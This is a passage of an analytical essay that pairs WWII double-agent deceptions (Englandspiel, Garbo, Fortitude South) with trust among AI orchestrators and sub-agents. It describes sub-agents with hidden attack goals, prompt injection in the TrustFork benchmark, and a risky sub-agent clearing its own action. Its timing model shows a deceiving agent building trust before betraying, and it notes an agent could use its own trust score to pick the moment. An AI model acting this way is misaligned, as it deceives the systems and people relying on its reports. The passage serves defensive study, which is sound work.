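Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, the Dutch officer who provided the recruits, refused to provide any more from the end of May 1943 because none of the agents sent for his plan had come back and he was hearing of more and more arrests. At the end of August two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped. Giskes immediately radioed London that the Gestapo had arrested both men and turned them into double agents. They reached Switzerland in November and reported that the whole organisation was in German hands. De Bruijne believed them, but his British counterpart did not. SOE arrested them when they arrived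 in London in February 1944, and they later spent several weeks in Brixton prison. Both men had given their true identities, but Giskes's message had made London doubt that they were free of German control and that their report was true, as both were.

In April 1944 Giskes ended the deception with a mocking message to the section's British chiefs. He later claimed he sent it over his channels on 1 April. But his memo from the time, which the CIA examined, lists one transmission that day, another on 3 April and part of a third on 4 April, after which London refused further contact.

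By October 1943, according to Lashmar and Staerck, SOE had sent 56 agents to the Netherlands. The Germans had met 43 of them on arrival, and only eight of the 56 survived. The Germans killed 36 of the captured agents at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. The air force lost 11 or 12 aircraft, depending on the source, and TracesOfWar puts the crew losses at 83 men. It also cites de Jong's estimate of 130 dead in all, including members of the resistance groups that the Germans infiltrated through the operation.

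### Incompetence, bad reception or a British plot

Bad reception explains why a single missing check looked innocent, but not the whole affair. MI6 noticed that Lauwers's check was missing, and London's reply to Jordaan shows that SOE noticed too. London also marked the check as missing on telegrams from another captured operator, Gerard van Hemert, but kept in contact with him.

Some participants and writers have concluded that the British knew and carried on deliberately, to mislead the Germans about an invasion or to tie down their troops. Lauwers believed this all his life. The first supply drop after his warning contained little of value and no transmitter, as he would have expected if the British were knowingly going along with the deception. The destruction of the telegrams and the long secrecy of the files encouraged the theory. Wolters's doctoral thesis, *Dossier Nordpol* (2003),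 ends with a chapter on an alternative explanation, and TracesOfWar counts him among those who suspect British foul play.

The case against this theory is stronger. The Allies did not choose their invasion site until 1943, when the game had been running for about a year. SOE had no authority to run such a deception, and nothing suggests that Germany enlarged its garrison in response. The Germans also knew that the sabotage army did not exist, so they had no reason to fear it. After the war MI6 burned SOE's telegrams from other countries as well as those from the Netherlands. One prominent advocate, Pieter Hans Hoets, withdrew the theory in 2006 because he had no solid evidence.

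The remaining explanation is error, made more likely by untrained staff, rivalry between the services and a shortage of other news from the Netherlands. The Spectator's 2002 review of M. R. D. Foot's official history adds another cause, a wish to believe anything but the worst. Van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would speak of "tunnel vision" rather than stupidity, and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy controlled their radios. The Japanese used Australian radios captured on Timor for a similar deception. Blizard's office was therefore not alone in this failure, though MI6's record shows that it was avoidable.

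### What names do to an orchestrator

An orchestrator usually sees a label for each sub-agent, such as the model's name, price tier or company family. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such labels affect which sub-agent an orchestrator trusts. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four sub-agents and an ordinary task with a hidden danger, such as a malicious add-on or a web page containing an injected instruction. One sub-agent has a private goal of ignoring the danger, carrying out the attack or gaining more authority. The other three work for the user. The orchestrator can work with the files only through a sub-agent it chooses.

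The benchmark has 30 scenarios with 63 variants each, or 1,890 tasks. The researchers ran these tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses (the software that connects an orchestrator to its sub-agents), and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

In one run, the user asked for more disk space. An add-on for cleaning the disk contained a script that deleted every cache directory. The labels showing each model's family were reversed, and the orchestrator gave the job to an outside model labeled as a member of its own family. The actual family member only inspected the script. Another sub-agent checked the work after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.

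When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems. An orchestrator can adopt risky advice without carrying out anything dangerous, so this figure doesn't measure harm. The system that scored 100%, built on Kimi-K2.6, had one of the lowest harm scores. The figure also excludes runs in which no sub-agent contradicted the risky response. When the orchestrator could consult as few sub-agents as it liked, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

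Labels strongly affected which responses the orchestrator obtained. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. Labels had a smaller effect on execution. The risky response governed execution in 18.1% of tasks with true family labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Swapping the displayed model names raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator adopted the risky response from 56.2% to 70.8%.

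Some of these differences may come from the line-up of models rather than the labels. Each scenario has 63 variants, one for each combination of seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three rules about how many sub-agents to consult. Each combination therefore isn't repeated with all four of the benchmark's line-ups, and in the paper's paired examples the line-up changes along with the label. A cleaner test would change only the label.

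The timing of a correction mattered too. Among tasks in which all four sub-agents reported and some evidence contradicted a response, the danger spread in 13.4% of those where the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action and 56.5% of those where it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a sub-agent in its own family, and in 3.3% after one from another family. But the same-family corrections more often came when the orchestrator had consulted the risky sub-agent first, so the orchestrator may have been harder to correct in those tasks.

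### Why proof of identity raised harm

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The first hid the sub-agents' identities behind neutral letters, the second attested their identities by checking each model against a trusted list, and the third required a fresh check before every change to the files. The table gives the average harm left at the end of a run, on a scale from 0 to 100.

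| Harness | No defence | Identities hidden | Identities attested | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation, which confirmed that each sub-agent ran on the model its label named, raised harm in all three harnesses, though the rise under OpenClaw is too small to mean much. The risky sub-agent passed because it did run on the named model. Its private goal was in its instructions, which attestation did not examine. The researchers conclude that attestation left the label in view and made it more credible. This fits the results, but the researchers did not measure the orchestrator's trust separately, and under Pi attestation improved most of the other safety measures.

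Hiding senders' identities helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses. The orchestrator missed fewer security risks and revised its choices more readily. But final harm rose slightly in two harnesses, and the orchestrator still has to judge the reports without a label to rely on.

The check before each change improved six of eight measures under OpenCode and Pi, but only two under OpenClaw, where the orchestrator saw a safer response much less often. The sub-agent about to make the change could satisfy the check by performing an approved read-only operation itself, so a risky sub-agent could in effect clear its own action. Under OpenCode, the average task took 341 seconds with this defence and 153 without it.

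### Signed identities and what they can cover

Agents from different companies increasingly find one another through published descriptions. In the Agent2Agent protocol, a shared standard for such contacts, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists who it is and what it can do. Mao and colleagues cite research in which forged cards diverted work to the wrong agent. They also cite two 2026 proposals, by Prakash and by Garzon and colleagues, that would use credentials to tie an agent's stated identity to a responsible party.

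Such credentials normally rely on digital signatures. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. If the signature also covers the time and a number used only once, an attacker can't pass off an old message as new. Lauwers's three leftover telegrams would have failed that check.

A signature is therefore a good defence against impersonation, but it doesn't stop a sub-agent from signing a false report because of an injected instruction. A trusted name can also make that report more persuasive. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' built-in preferences for some sources over others, which influence what the models write. A valid signature would strengthen such a preference whether or not the source deserved it.

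The harness could avoid this side effect by verifying signatures itself, rejecting any message that fails, and showing the orchestrator only neutral letters in place of senders' names. This would protect the orchestrator from impostors without giving it a brand name to favour. Mao and colleagues tested attestation and hidden identities separately, so the combination is still untried.

AI systems have no good equivalent of the wartime security check for detecting whether a sub-agent is under someone else's control. The wartime check worked, if the receiver paid attention, because Lauwers knew he was a prisoner and chose to leave something out of his messages. A sub-agent that mistakes an injected instruction for part of its job will include a secret mark as usual, because it has no reason to leave it out. Evidence of control has to come from outside the sub-agent's message, starting with a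 record of the text it read before it wrote the report.

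## Trusting a source because of its record

A receiver who cannot tell whether someone else controls a source can still check whether the source's earlier reports proved true. Britain's Double-Cross System exploited this during the Second World War. MI5, the internal security service, controlled German spies who kept reporting to Germany. It protected their reputations for years so that the Germans would believe them when a lie mattered most.

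### How MI5 built up its agents

*The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is an insider's account of the methods. Masterman, an Oxford historian, ran the Twenty Committee, which decided what double agents could tell the enemy. HistoryNet quotes the committee's initial instructions "to keep our agents sufficiently well fed with accurate information".

Much of what the agents sent was therefore true. A new agent was a liability for months or even years, because he gave the Germans facts and MI5 got little in return. The committee weighed the harm each fact might do against what the agent might later achieve. Masterman thought the harm had usually been small, since MI5 established many agents without giving away anything especially secret.

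The reports also had to contain what a real spy could have found out. If the Germans told an agent to report on factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 sent him or a substitute there to look around as cautiously as a spy would. The committee also compared the agents' messages to make sure they didn't contradict one another on obvious facts or agree too closely.

An agent's answers could influence what the Germans asked next. An agent in East Anglia might face detailed questions about local troops that MI5 did not want to answer. He would say he had heard rumours of important troop movements in Scotland, and offer to go and look. The Germans usually accepted, so the agent then reported on a subject the British had prepared. His record would look as if the Germans had tested him with their own questions, even though he had helped to choose them.

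Masterman claims that MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)* disputes how complete that control was. It describes a parachutist, Willem ter Braak, who landed in the autumn of 1940 and stayed at large until his death in Cambridge the following spring. But he died long before the main deceptions, so he could not have contradicted them.

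### Garbo's career as a trusted source

Garbo was the cover name of a Spanish agent. British officials turned down his offer to spy for them in January 1941, so he persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to employ him, intending to deceive it. The Germans believed he left for England in July, but he stayed in Lisbon for nine months and wrote his reports with the help of a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable.

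He knew so little about England that he could not convert pence into shillings, which made his expense accounts very odd. The Germans came to trust him anyway. They once asked whether armoured units were moving south through Hertfordshire and Bedfordshire, and a little later he reported such units passing through Guildford, farther south. When he invented a convoy from Liverpool to Malta, the Germans made elaborate preparations to intercept it.

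Garbo's months in Lisbon don't fit Masterman's rule that a lie will be believed only if it rests on earlier truth. Many of Garbo's reports were close to the truth, but he was guessing, and he told the Germans what they expected to hear. His reputation therefore depended on how plausible he sounded as well as on how often he was right, and it survived even his report of a convoy that did not exist.

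The British smuggled the double agent Garbo to England in April 1942, and he kept reporting to the Germans from there with a growing team of invented informants. By June 1944 the Germans trusted him enough for the British to give away a real secret to strengthen his reputation. They had him send a warning of the Normandy invasion a few hours before the first troops landed, too late for the defenders to use it. Nobody at the German radio station in Madrid was listening when he first called, so the warning arrived even later. Garbo could then complain to the Germans that he had done his job and they had let him down. Three days later he relied on this credibility when he sent them a false message.

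Anyone who scored Garbo only on accuracy would have given him full marks for that warning. A useful record also has to show when each report arrived and whether the receiver could still have acted on it.

The amount Garbo transmitted by radio also gave the Germans a reason to doubt him, regardless of what his messages contained. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios* asks why the committee let him transmit so much. Direction-finding equipment can locate an illegal transmitter, so a genuine spy who stayed on the air that long should have worried about being caught.

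### The agent MI5 could not discredit

MI5 once tried to ruin an agent's reputation with the Germans so that they would realise he was under British control and form a false idea of how the British ran such agents. The other agents, whom MI5 handled differently, would then seem genuine. MI5 had him make mistakes that Masterman called "crass and blatant", but the Germans went on believing that he was genuine and reliable.

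Heuer considers this perhaps the most extreme example of people fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe. Masterman puts more weight on how German military intelligence, the Abwehr, worked. Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run his own agent, and his prestige and presumably his income depended on that agent's reputation. The same officer received the agent's reports first and defended the agent when Berlin had doubts. His superiors rarely knew a case well enough to notice a contradiction, and might not learn which agent a report came from.

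The two explanations call for different remedies. A reader new to the case might correct a fixed belief, but if the problem is the officer's interests, someone other than the recruiter has to track the source's accuracy. Masterman's one-paragraph account of a single failed attempt isn't enough to show which mattered more.

A report that proved false did not usually destroy the Germans' trust in an agent. The British used agents several times to suggest that an invasion of Norway was coming, and each time they expected to lose them. But when no invasion came, the Germans had more believable explanations than treachery. The Allies might have changed their plans, the agent might have exaggerated, or the British might have fooled him with dummy landing craft.

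In October 1942 the Germans asked an agent called Dragonfly whether a new operation was coming in the Atlantic or Africa. He replied that several soldiers expected an attack on northern France, and that he saw no signs on the south coast of an operation against Africa. Three weeks later the Allies landed in North Africa. His answer did not damage his credibility with the Germans, because an honest agent on the south coast would have believed the British cover story.

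### When a deceiver should use a trusted source

MI5 had to decide which lies were worth the risk of losing an agent. According to Masterman, a naval officer would want to use an agent immediately if it might save a ship, while the MI5 officer who had built him up would want to wait for a more important use. Waiting was also dangerous, because in 1943 the staff feared that a single blunder would expose all their agents before the invasion of France. Masterman doubted that the system could have lasted if D-Day had been delayed until the end of 1944.

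Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) treats this as a general problem that also arises with broken codes and new weapons. The stakes vary from one occasion to the next, the deceiver doesn't control them, and using the asset may reveal it. Under these conditions, the best rule is to save the asset until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use it.

One of Axelrod's examples is a dice game with the same results as one in which each throw costs $3.50 and the player can stop at any throw and collect $3 per spot. A player who accepts the first throw gains $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average gain to $8.25, but holding out for a six loses $3 on average.

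Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to computer attacks and give a formula for the value of the asset:

value = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold on any one occasion, and G is the average gain when they do. P is the chance that an unused asset survives until the next occasion, and S is the chance that it survives being used. The discount factor w is 1 if a later gain is worth as much as an immediate one, and less than 1 if waiting makes a gain worth less.

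Suppose the stakes are 1 on 90% of occasions, 10 on 9% and 100 on 1%. Waiting alone doesn't reduce the value (w = 1), but the deceiver has a 5% chance of losing an unused asset after each occasion (P = 0.95), and using it always destroys it (S = 0). If the deceiver uses the asset only when the stakes are at least 10, p is 0.1 and G is 19, so the value is 1.9 divided by 0.145, or about 13.1.

| Use the asset when stakes reach | Chance of using it before losing it | Average gain if used | Expected value |
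|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 69% | 19 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 17% | 100 | 16.8 |

The deceiver does best by waiting for stakes of 100, even though it will lose the asset unused about five times in six. Until then, the source can report as truthfully as an honest one. A clean record on small matters is therefore weak evidence of what the source will do on a large one. Axelrod adds that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes are high.

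The answer changes if the source has a 90% chance of keeping the target's trust after a lie (S = 0.9). The three thresholds are then worth about 28, 35 and 20, so the deceiver should use the source whenever the stakes reach 10. This fits Masterman's later regret that MI5 had been too cautious, since its agents were still trusted after lying far more often than it had expected.

Every policy open to the receiver has a drawback. Continuing to trust sources that have misled him makes frequent lies worthwhile, while dropping a source after one lie gives a deceiver a reason to save that lie for when it will do the most damage.

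But he can make the stakes more even. Axelrod and Iliev find that when the stakes never vary, the deceiver should use the asset as soon as possible and gains nothing by building up trust first. Axelrod suggests writing some treaties in stages of similar importance, such as a gradual withdrawal of troops, so that neither side has an unusually good moment to cheat. In the server example, the orchestrator could restore the backup to a separate copy first, which would limit what one false report could destroy.

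The model simplifies what MI5 did. MI5's agents mixed some false reports with true ones before their major deception in 1944. By late 1942 the Chiefs of Staff considered it safe to exaggerate British military strength by about 10%, and the agents had already helped with the cover plans for North Africa. MI5 could also judge how far the Germans trusted an agent, because it had secret sources on their reactions and saw how much they paid him. An AI agent that can see its own trust score would have similar help in deciding when to deceive.

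### What a clean record can show

A spy's record can be suspiciously good, like the Dutch radio traffic with too few coding mistakes. An honest spy who is right about small matters 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting 20 reports in a row right. A controlled spy could do it every time, because his controllers know the truth.

The record is still good evidence that the source is competent. A source who guessed and was right half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 reports right. So a long run of correct reports can rule out carelessness, but the source could still be under someone else's control.

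A source's record may also include no reports of the kind that matters most. Suppose the database sub-agent has made 200 reports, all correct. Under Laplace's rule of succession, used earlier for Lauwers's security check, the chance that its next report is correct is 201 in 202, or 99.5%. But if only one report in a thousand recommends something destructive, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 did. The orchestrator would then be using a score from routine work to decide whether to overwrite a database. This would be a mistake even if nobody had tampered with the sub-agent, because diagnosing a corrupt database may be harder than its usual work.

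### Grading the source and the report separately

MI5 graded its own agents on whether the Germans trusted them and whether they could plausibly have obtained the facts they reported. An agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Masterman thought a seaman who saw convoys could be worth more than a friend of a Cabinet minister, because German staff officers wanted facts they could interpret for themselves. An AI system that receives a report can also check whether the source had access to the facts. A sub-agent that has read only the logs, for example, can't know whether the backup is sound.

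The Admiralty system, which NATO forces later adopted, grades a source separately from its report. Raters give the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). They use F for a source and 6 for information they cannot judge. A trusted spy's unsupported rumour might be A3, where 3 means possibly true, while a known liar's story might be E1 if other sources confirm it.

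The system works only if raters judge the source and the claim separately. Research for the US Army in the 1960s found that raters tended to give matching grades, such as B with 2, so the second grade often added little to the first. Even a careful rater would probably have given Garbo a high letter, so the number is the better protection, provided that it comes from evidence about the claim itself. If the orchestrator has a restore recommendation graded A3, it should not treat the claim as more credible than a 3 because the source has an A.

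### Confidence scores among AI agents

Some multi-agent systems decide whose answer to follow by asking each agent how confident it is. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one agent lies about its confidence. (In computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may fail in any way, including by sending false messages.) Each group had four strong models, two weaker ones and an adversary that always claimed full confidence.

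The researchers compared an earlier method, which relies on the agents' own confidence scores, with a new one they call Self-Anchored Consensus. In the new method, each agent scores the other agents' answers itself. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, but only if they score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest.

The table shows the average accuracy of the four strong models before and after the discussion, with every agent able to message every other.

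| Test | Agents report their own confidence | Agents score one another's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |

The commonsense test is small, but the difference is very large. A liar can easily claim to be confident. A reputation based on past results is harder to fake, though MI5 showed that a deceiver can build one by sending true reports. Self-Anchored Consensus uses neither and scores each answer afresh, so an agent can't build trust on easy questions and then exploit it on a hard one.

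With this method, seven agents discussing a question for three rounds would make 49 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each answered once. The method also depends on agents being able to judge an answer by reading it, which is easier for a mathematics problem than for a report that a database is corrupt. The adversary in these tests was unreliable from the start, so the tests don't show how well the method would work against an agent that behaved well for months and then betrayed the others.

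### Betrayal or one poisoned input

Lee and colleagues distinguish faulty agents, which follow the rules but make mistakes, from adversarial agents, which don't follow the rules. The other agents can't tell which kind they are dealing with. A reliable sub-agent that reads a poisoned log is even harder to classify, because its report on that log helps the attacker but its next report may be reliable.

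An average score handles both cases badly. If the sub-agent with 200 correct reports then makes a false one, Laplace's estimate falls only from 99.5% to 99.0%. An orchestrator using that score would still trust the agent, even if the false report was a deliberate betrayal. But if the orchestrator bans any agent after one serious error, it may lose a good one. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the weaker models stayed in the group, and their accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 26% to 34%.

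After the false alarms about Norway, the Germans had to decide whether their agent had deceived them or had been fooled. They concluded that the British had fooled an honest agent, which was a reasonable explanation of one false report but was wrong. The same question arises when an AI agent gives a false report. If the source material is at fault, other agents that read it are likely to go wrong too, and the original agent should do well with clean material. If the agent is at fault, its errors may keep helping the same party even when the material is unrelated. But doing well with clean material doesn't prove that the agent is honest, because an agent waiting for a bigger opportunity to deceive would also do well.

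The orchestrator should also respond differently to a poisoned input than to a betrayal. After a poisoned input, it needs to withdraw the log and recheck every report that drew on it, but it can keep the sub-agent. After a betrayal, it has to remove the sub-agent and recheck all its reports, including the correct ones, since some may have drawn attention away from the real fault, much as a rumour about Scotland drew German questions away from East Anglia.

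## Corroboration by other sources

A second source can support a report when nobody knows how reliable the first is, but it adds evidence only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If two sub-agents check a database by reading the same false log, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence about the database.

### Three reports, or one report three times

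In the server example, the odds that a restore is needed start at 1 to 9, and a recommendation to restore has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three sub-agents recommend a restore and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds rise to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. If the second and third sub-agents copied the first, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability is 31%, even though the orchestrator might read the same three sentences in both cases.

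Sources often share some causes of error but not others. Suppose that in one in ten of the cases that need no restore, the log contains false entries that mislead every sub-agent that reads it. Each sub-agent's own mistakes bring its total rate of false recommendations up to the usual 20%. All three will then recommend a restore in about 10% of the cases that don't need one, nearly always because of the log, and in 51% of the cases that do. The ratio is about 5 and the probability that a restore is needed is about 36%, so the second and third reports have added only five percentage points.

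Adding more readers of the same log can't solve this. The log will still mislead all of them in one case in ten, so the ratio for a unanimous recommendation can't exceed 10, and the probability can't exceed 53%. Two sub-agents would do better if one read the log and the other examined the database files. If they had the same error rates but separate causes of error, their agreement would put the probability at 64%.

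### The effective number of sources

When sources estimate a quantity, such as the number of enemy divisions, a standard formula shows how much their shared errors cost. It uses the correlation between their errors, r, which is 0 if one source's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if the errors always move together. If n equally accurate sources each have errors with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent sources has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

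effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with r = 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. A hundred such sources count as 1.98, and the total can never exceed 2, however many are added.

The formula can give too much weight to yes-or-no reports. In the example of the false log, the correlation r between the sub-agents' errors is about 0.44 when no restore is needed, so the three count as 1.6 sources. But 1.6 independent reports would give a probability of 50%, and the correct figure is 36%. In addition, r has to be estimated from past errors, and an attacker who finds a file that every sub-agent reads can raise r without warning.

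### How Fortitude South produced agreement

In 1944 the Allies told the Germans through several channels that the First US Army Group, a notional force under General Patton, was gathering in south-east England to land at the Pas-de-Calais.

The Germans already thought highly of Garbo, and he seemed to have a whole network behind him. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, counts 27 informants, all of them invented. They let Garbo report from many places at once and gave him someone to blame and disown if the Germans found that a report was false. When an informant became inconvenient, the British could invent a fatal illness for him or an arrest by MI5. A German analyst who counted the informants as separate sources would have had 27 sources with r = 1, an effective number of one.

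Brutus was a more convincing second source because he was a real person, a Polish air force officer named Roman Garby-Czerniawski. The Germans had captured him, recruited him and sent him to England in 1942, where he offered his services to MI5. They had good reason to think that he and Garbo could not have made the same mistake, but the British controlled what both men reported. In Fortitude North, the part of the plan that threatened Norway, Garbo's network reported that a British Fourth Army had its headquarters in Edinburgh, and Brutus described the badges of its units. Two more controlled agents, in Iceland, supported this story by reporting that American troops there, including three fictitious Ranger battalions, were preparing to join the invasion.

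The radio deception used real transmissions. When a unit moved south to embark, it stopped transmitting, and a small team continued its traffic from the old location. Other teams produced the traffic of units that never existed. The British believed the Germans could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours, so German direction-finding may have been accurate and still misled the analysts about who was transmitting. Some of the effort in the north may have been wasted, because the Germans had moved radio reconnaissance units from Norway to Finland to listen to the Russians.

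The dummy equipment is now the best-known part of the deception. Skylighters, a website with wartime photographs of the equipment, describes inflatable tanks, wooden guns and imitation aircraft. But Ghost Bombers' *Postscript*, part of a study of German air reconnaissance, finds no evidence that German aircraft photographed the dummies in eastern England, or that the dummies influenced the German naval staff's assessment on D-Day.

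Accounts differ on how much the radio traffic contributed. FAS's *Fortitude South* gives it a major role, but notes that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports. According to Tavares, British intelligence concluded after the war that the Germans got their picture of the invasion armies almost entirely from Garbo, Brutus and their associates. If so, the Germans depended more heavily on a single origin than the number of channels suggests.

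The British could also adjust the story using decoded German messages. These showed which reports the Germans doubted, so an agent could withdraw a claim they doubted. When the messages showed that the Germans already believed in a British army in the north with an American corps attached, Garbo's network reported the same force. The agents' agreement with the German analysts was therefore no more independent than their agreement with one another.

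### What German aircraft saw

The Germans did have reports that the British did not write, those from their own reconnaissance aircraft. Gaul's *GAF (German Air Force, Luftwaffe) and the Invasion of Normandy*, a study based on German records, describes what the aircraft found in April 1944. They photographed enough shipping to carry three divisions around Portsmouth and Southampton, another two and a half around Plymouth, and one at Falmouth. They saw no concentration of ships in Scotland, so reconnaissance did not support the agents' reports of a landing in Norway. Two sets of photographs of the Thames estuary, a natural starting point for a landing at Calais, showed no preparations either.

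By the end of May the Germans calculated that the Allies had ships for about sixteen and a half divisions. Yet Gaul puts the German estimate of the forces in Britain at 90 divisions and 22 brigades. Tavares puts the German estimate for May lower, at 79 divisions, when the true number was 52. In January the Germans had counted 55 when there were 37.

The photographs did not correct these estimates because they showed ships, and an army can be much larger than the force it can land at one time. The Germans would have expected to see roughly the same shipping whether Britain held 52 divisions or 90. To tell those numbers apart, they needed to inspect the camps where the extra divisions were supposed to be.

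The Germans rarely got the chance to check agents' reports by aerial reconnaissance. A flight over the Thames in April 1944 was the first since September 1943, according to Ghost Bombers' *April 1944*. The last satisfactory photographs of the south coast dated from 24 May, and British fighters and icing stopped two more attempts that month. British air intelligence hesitated to believe that the Germans were achieving so little. In weekly reviews quoted in Ghost Bombers' *May 1944*, it warned that there might have been successful flights it didn't know about.

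An empty Thames also fitted the cover story. In that story, the main landing would come at Calais 45 days after the one in Normandy, so its ships might not have assembled yet.

The photographs were more useful for working out where the first landing force would sail from, and they pointed correctly to the Portsmouth area. But ships from Portsmouth could sail to either coast. The German navy thought the mouth of the Seine a likely target, while the army and the supreme command thought the coast between Dunkirk and Dieppe more likely. Heavy bombing between the Scheldt and the Seine supported the second view. The Germans could see the bomb damage without relying on any agent, but the Allies had chosen the targets, and direct observation is poor corroboration when the opponent arranges what there is to observe.

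On D-Day, the German naval staff still expected the main blow around Dunkirk and Dieppe, partly because of the bombing. That morning two German fighters managed a long flight over the Thames estuary, Margate and Hastings, and saw a troop camp at Dungeness. According to Ghost Bombers, this was the kind of flight the Germans needed to find out whether a second landing was coming. A series of such flights in May would have been a far better check on Garbo than another agent.

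### Did the Germans inflate their own estimate?

Some writers blame a German officer for part of the error. Colonel von Roenne, who had accepted the Mincemeat letters the year before, ran the office that estimated Allied strength. Bowen's review of *Bodyguard of Lies*, Anthony Cave Brown's history of the deception, retells a story, qualified with "if true", that the SS intelligence service was halving von Roenne's figures before passing them on. According to the story, he reluctantly began to double them, and the SS service then stopped halving them and passed on the inflated figures. A passage on Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron von Roenne* claims instead that he exaggerated on purpose from 1943 because he hated the Nazi regime.

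The numbers don't fit the doubling story well. If von Roenne had doubled an accurate count, the German figure in May would have been 104. It was 79, about one and a half times the true number. The ratio was about the same in January, although the doubling is supposed to have begun early in 1944.

The German lists also contained invented formations that the agents had reported, with their locations. Doubling a total would not have produced those. The agents' reports are therefore the better explanation, though von Roenne may have chosen the higher figure when he was in doubt. The lists are better evidence of German belief than the Abwehr's praise for its agents because, as Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* points out, a report that the Abwehr accepted did not necessarily convince the high command.

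### Jones's Lemma

The American deception maxims include one named after R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence during the war. Jones's Lemma holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information. Within limits, however, the target is more likely to believe the deception if the deceiver controls more of those channels.

Suppose a deceiver has an 80% chance of fooling any one channel he doesn't control, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. His chance of fooling all five of five such channels is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Adding a channel he controls doesn't lower his chances, and it makes the story look better supported. In 1944 the Germans had many channels that the Allies controlled and very few that they didn't.

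In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, Jones similarly described a contest in which the target tries to open as many channels as possible and the opponent tries to block them or send "false, and preferably consistent, signals" through them. He advised the target to add channels and make each one more sophisticated, so that the opponent would find it harder to make a false signal match a real one.

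He also warned against telling sources too much about what the service already knows, because they may unconsciously colour their reports to fit. In an AI system, if every sub-agent read the same first diagnosis, their errors would become correlated even without an attacker.

The war in Ukraine is a hard test for the lemma because both sides have so many sensors. In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) argue that cheap satellites, drones and commercial imagery now give almost any force some ability to see through a deception. Yet both sides still use deception. Russia launches dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences. Before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recorded voices, and robotic vehicles then attacked elsewhere.

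These cases are compatible with the lemma if a channel means a separate way of being right, rather than a separate device. Ten radars that detect a decoy are all correct that something is flying, but perhaps none of them can tell whether it carries a warhead. A sensor that responds to a different property, such as heat or engine noise, could add more information than ten more radars would, unless the decoy imitates that property too. Decoys can also succeed without fooling anyone for long, because a defender has only minutes to decide and a limited supply of missiles.

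Ryan and Singer also note that an enemy can insert false data into the networks that combine sensor readings, which could make many sensors fail together. Their examples show that deception still works, but Ryan and Singer don't count failed attempts, so the examples can't show whether deception has become harder overall.

### The Niger uranium claims

In circular reporting, a claim passes from one organisation to another and comes back looking like independent confirmation. A false report can therefore seem to gain support even when no deceiver controls several channels.

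Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA issued three reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. All three came from Italian intelligence, and the second included what it presented as the text of the agreement. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the sale. The following month, French officials told the United States that they too had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger.

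An analyst could have counted three intelligence reports, a set of documents and a second foreign government as separate sources. But the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry found that the French had based their assessment on the same documents. American officials learned this only on 4 March 2003. Three days later, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier.

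Britain had made a similar claim in September 2002, but Lord Butler's official review in 2004 concluded that the British had not seen the forgeries when they made their assessment. They had relied on other intelligence about a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999, and Butler considered the claim that Iraq had sought uranium well-founded. However, outsiders cannot examine that intelligence to judge how independent it was, and evidence that Iraq sought uranium would not show that Niger had agreed to sell any.

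### Shared errors among language models

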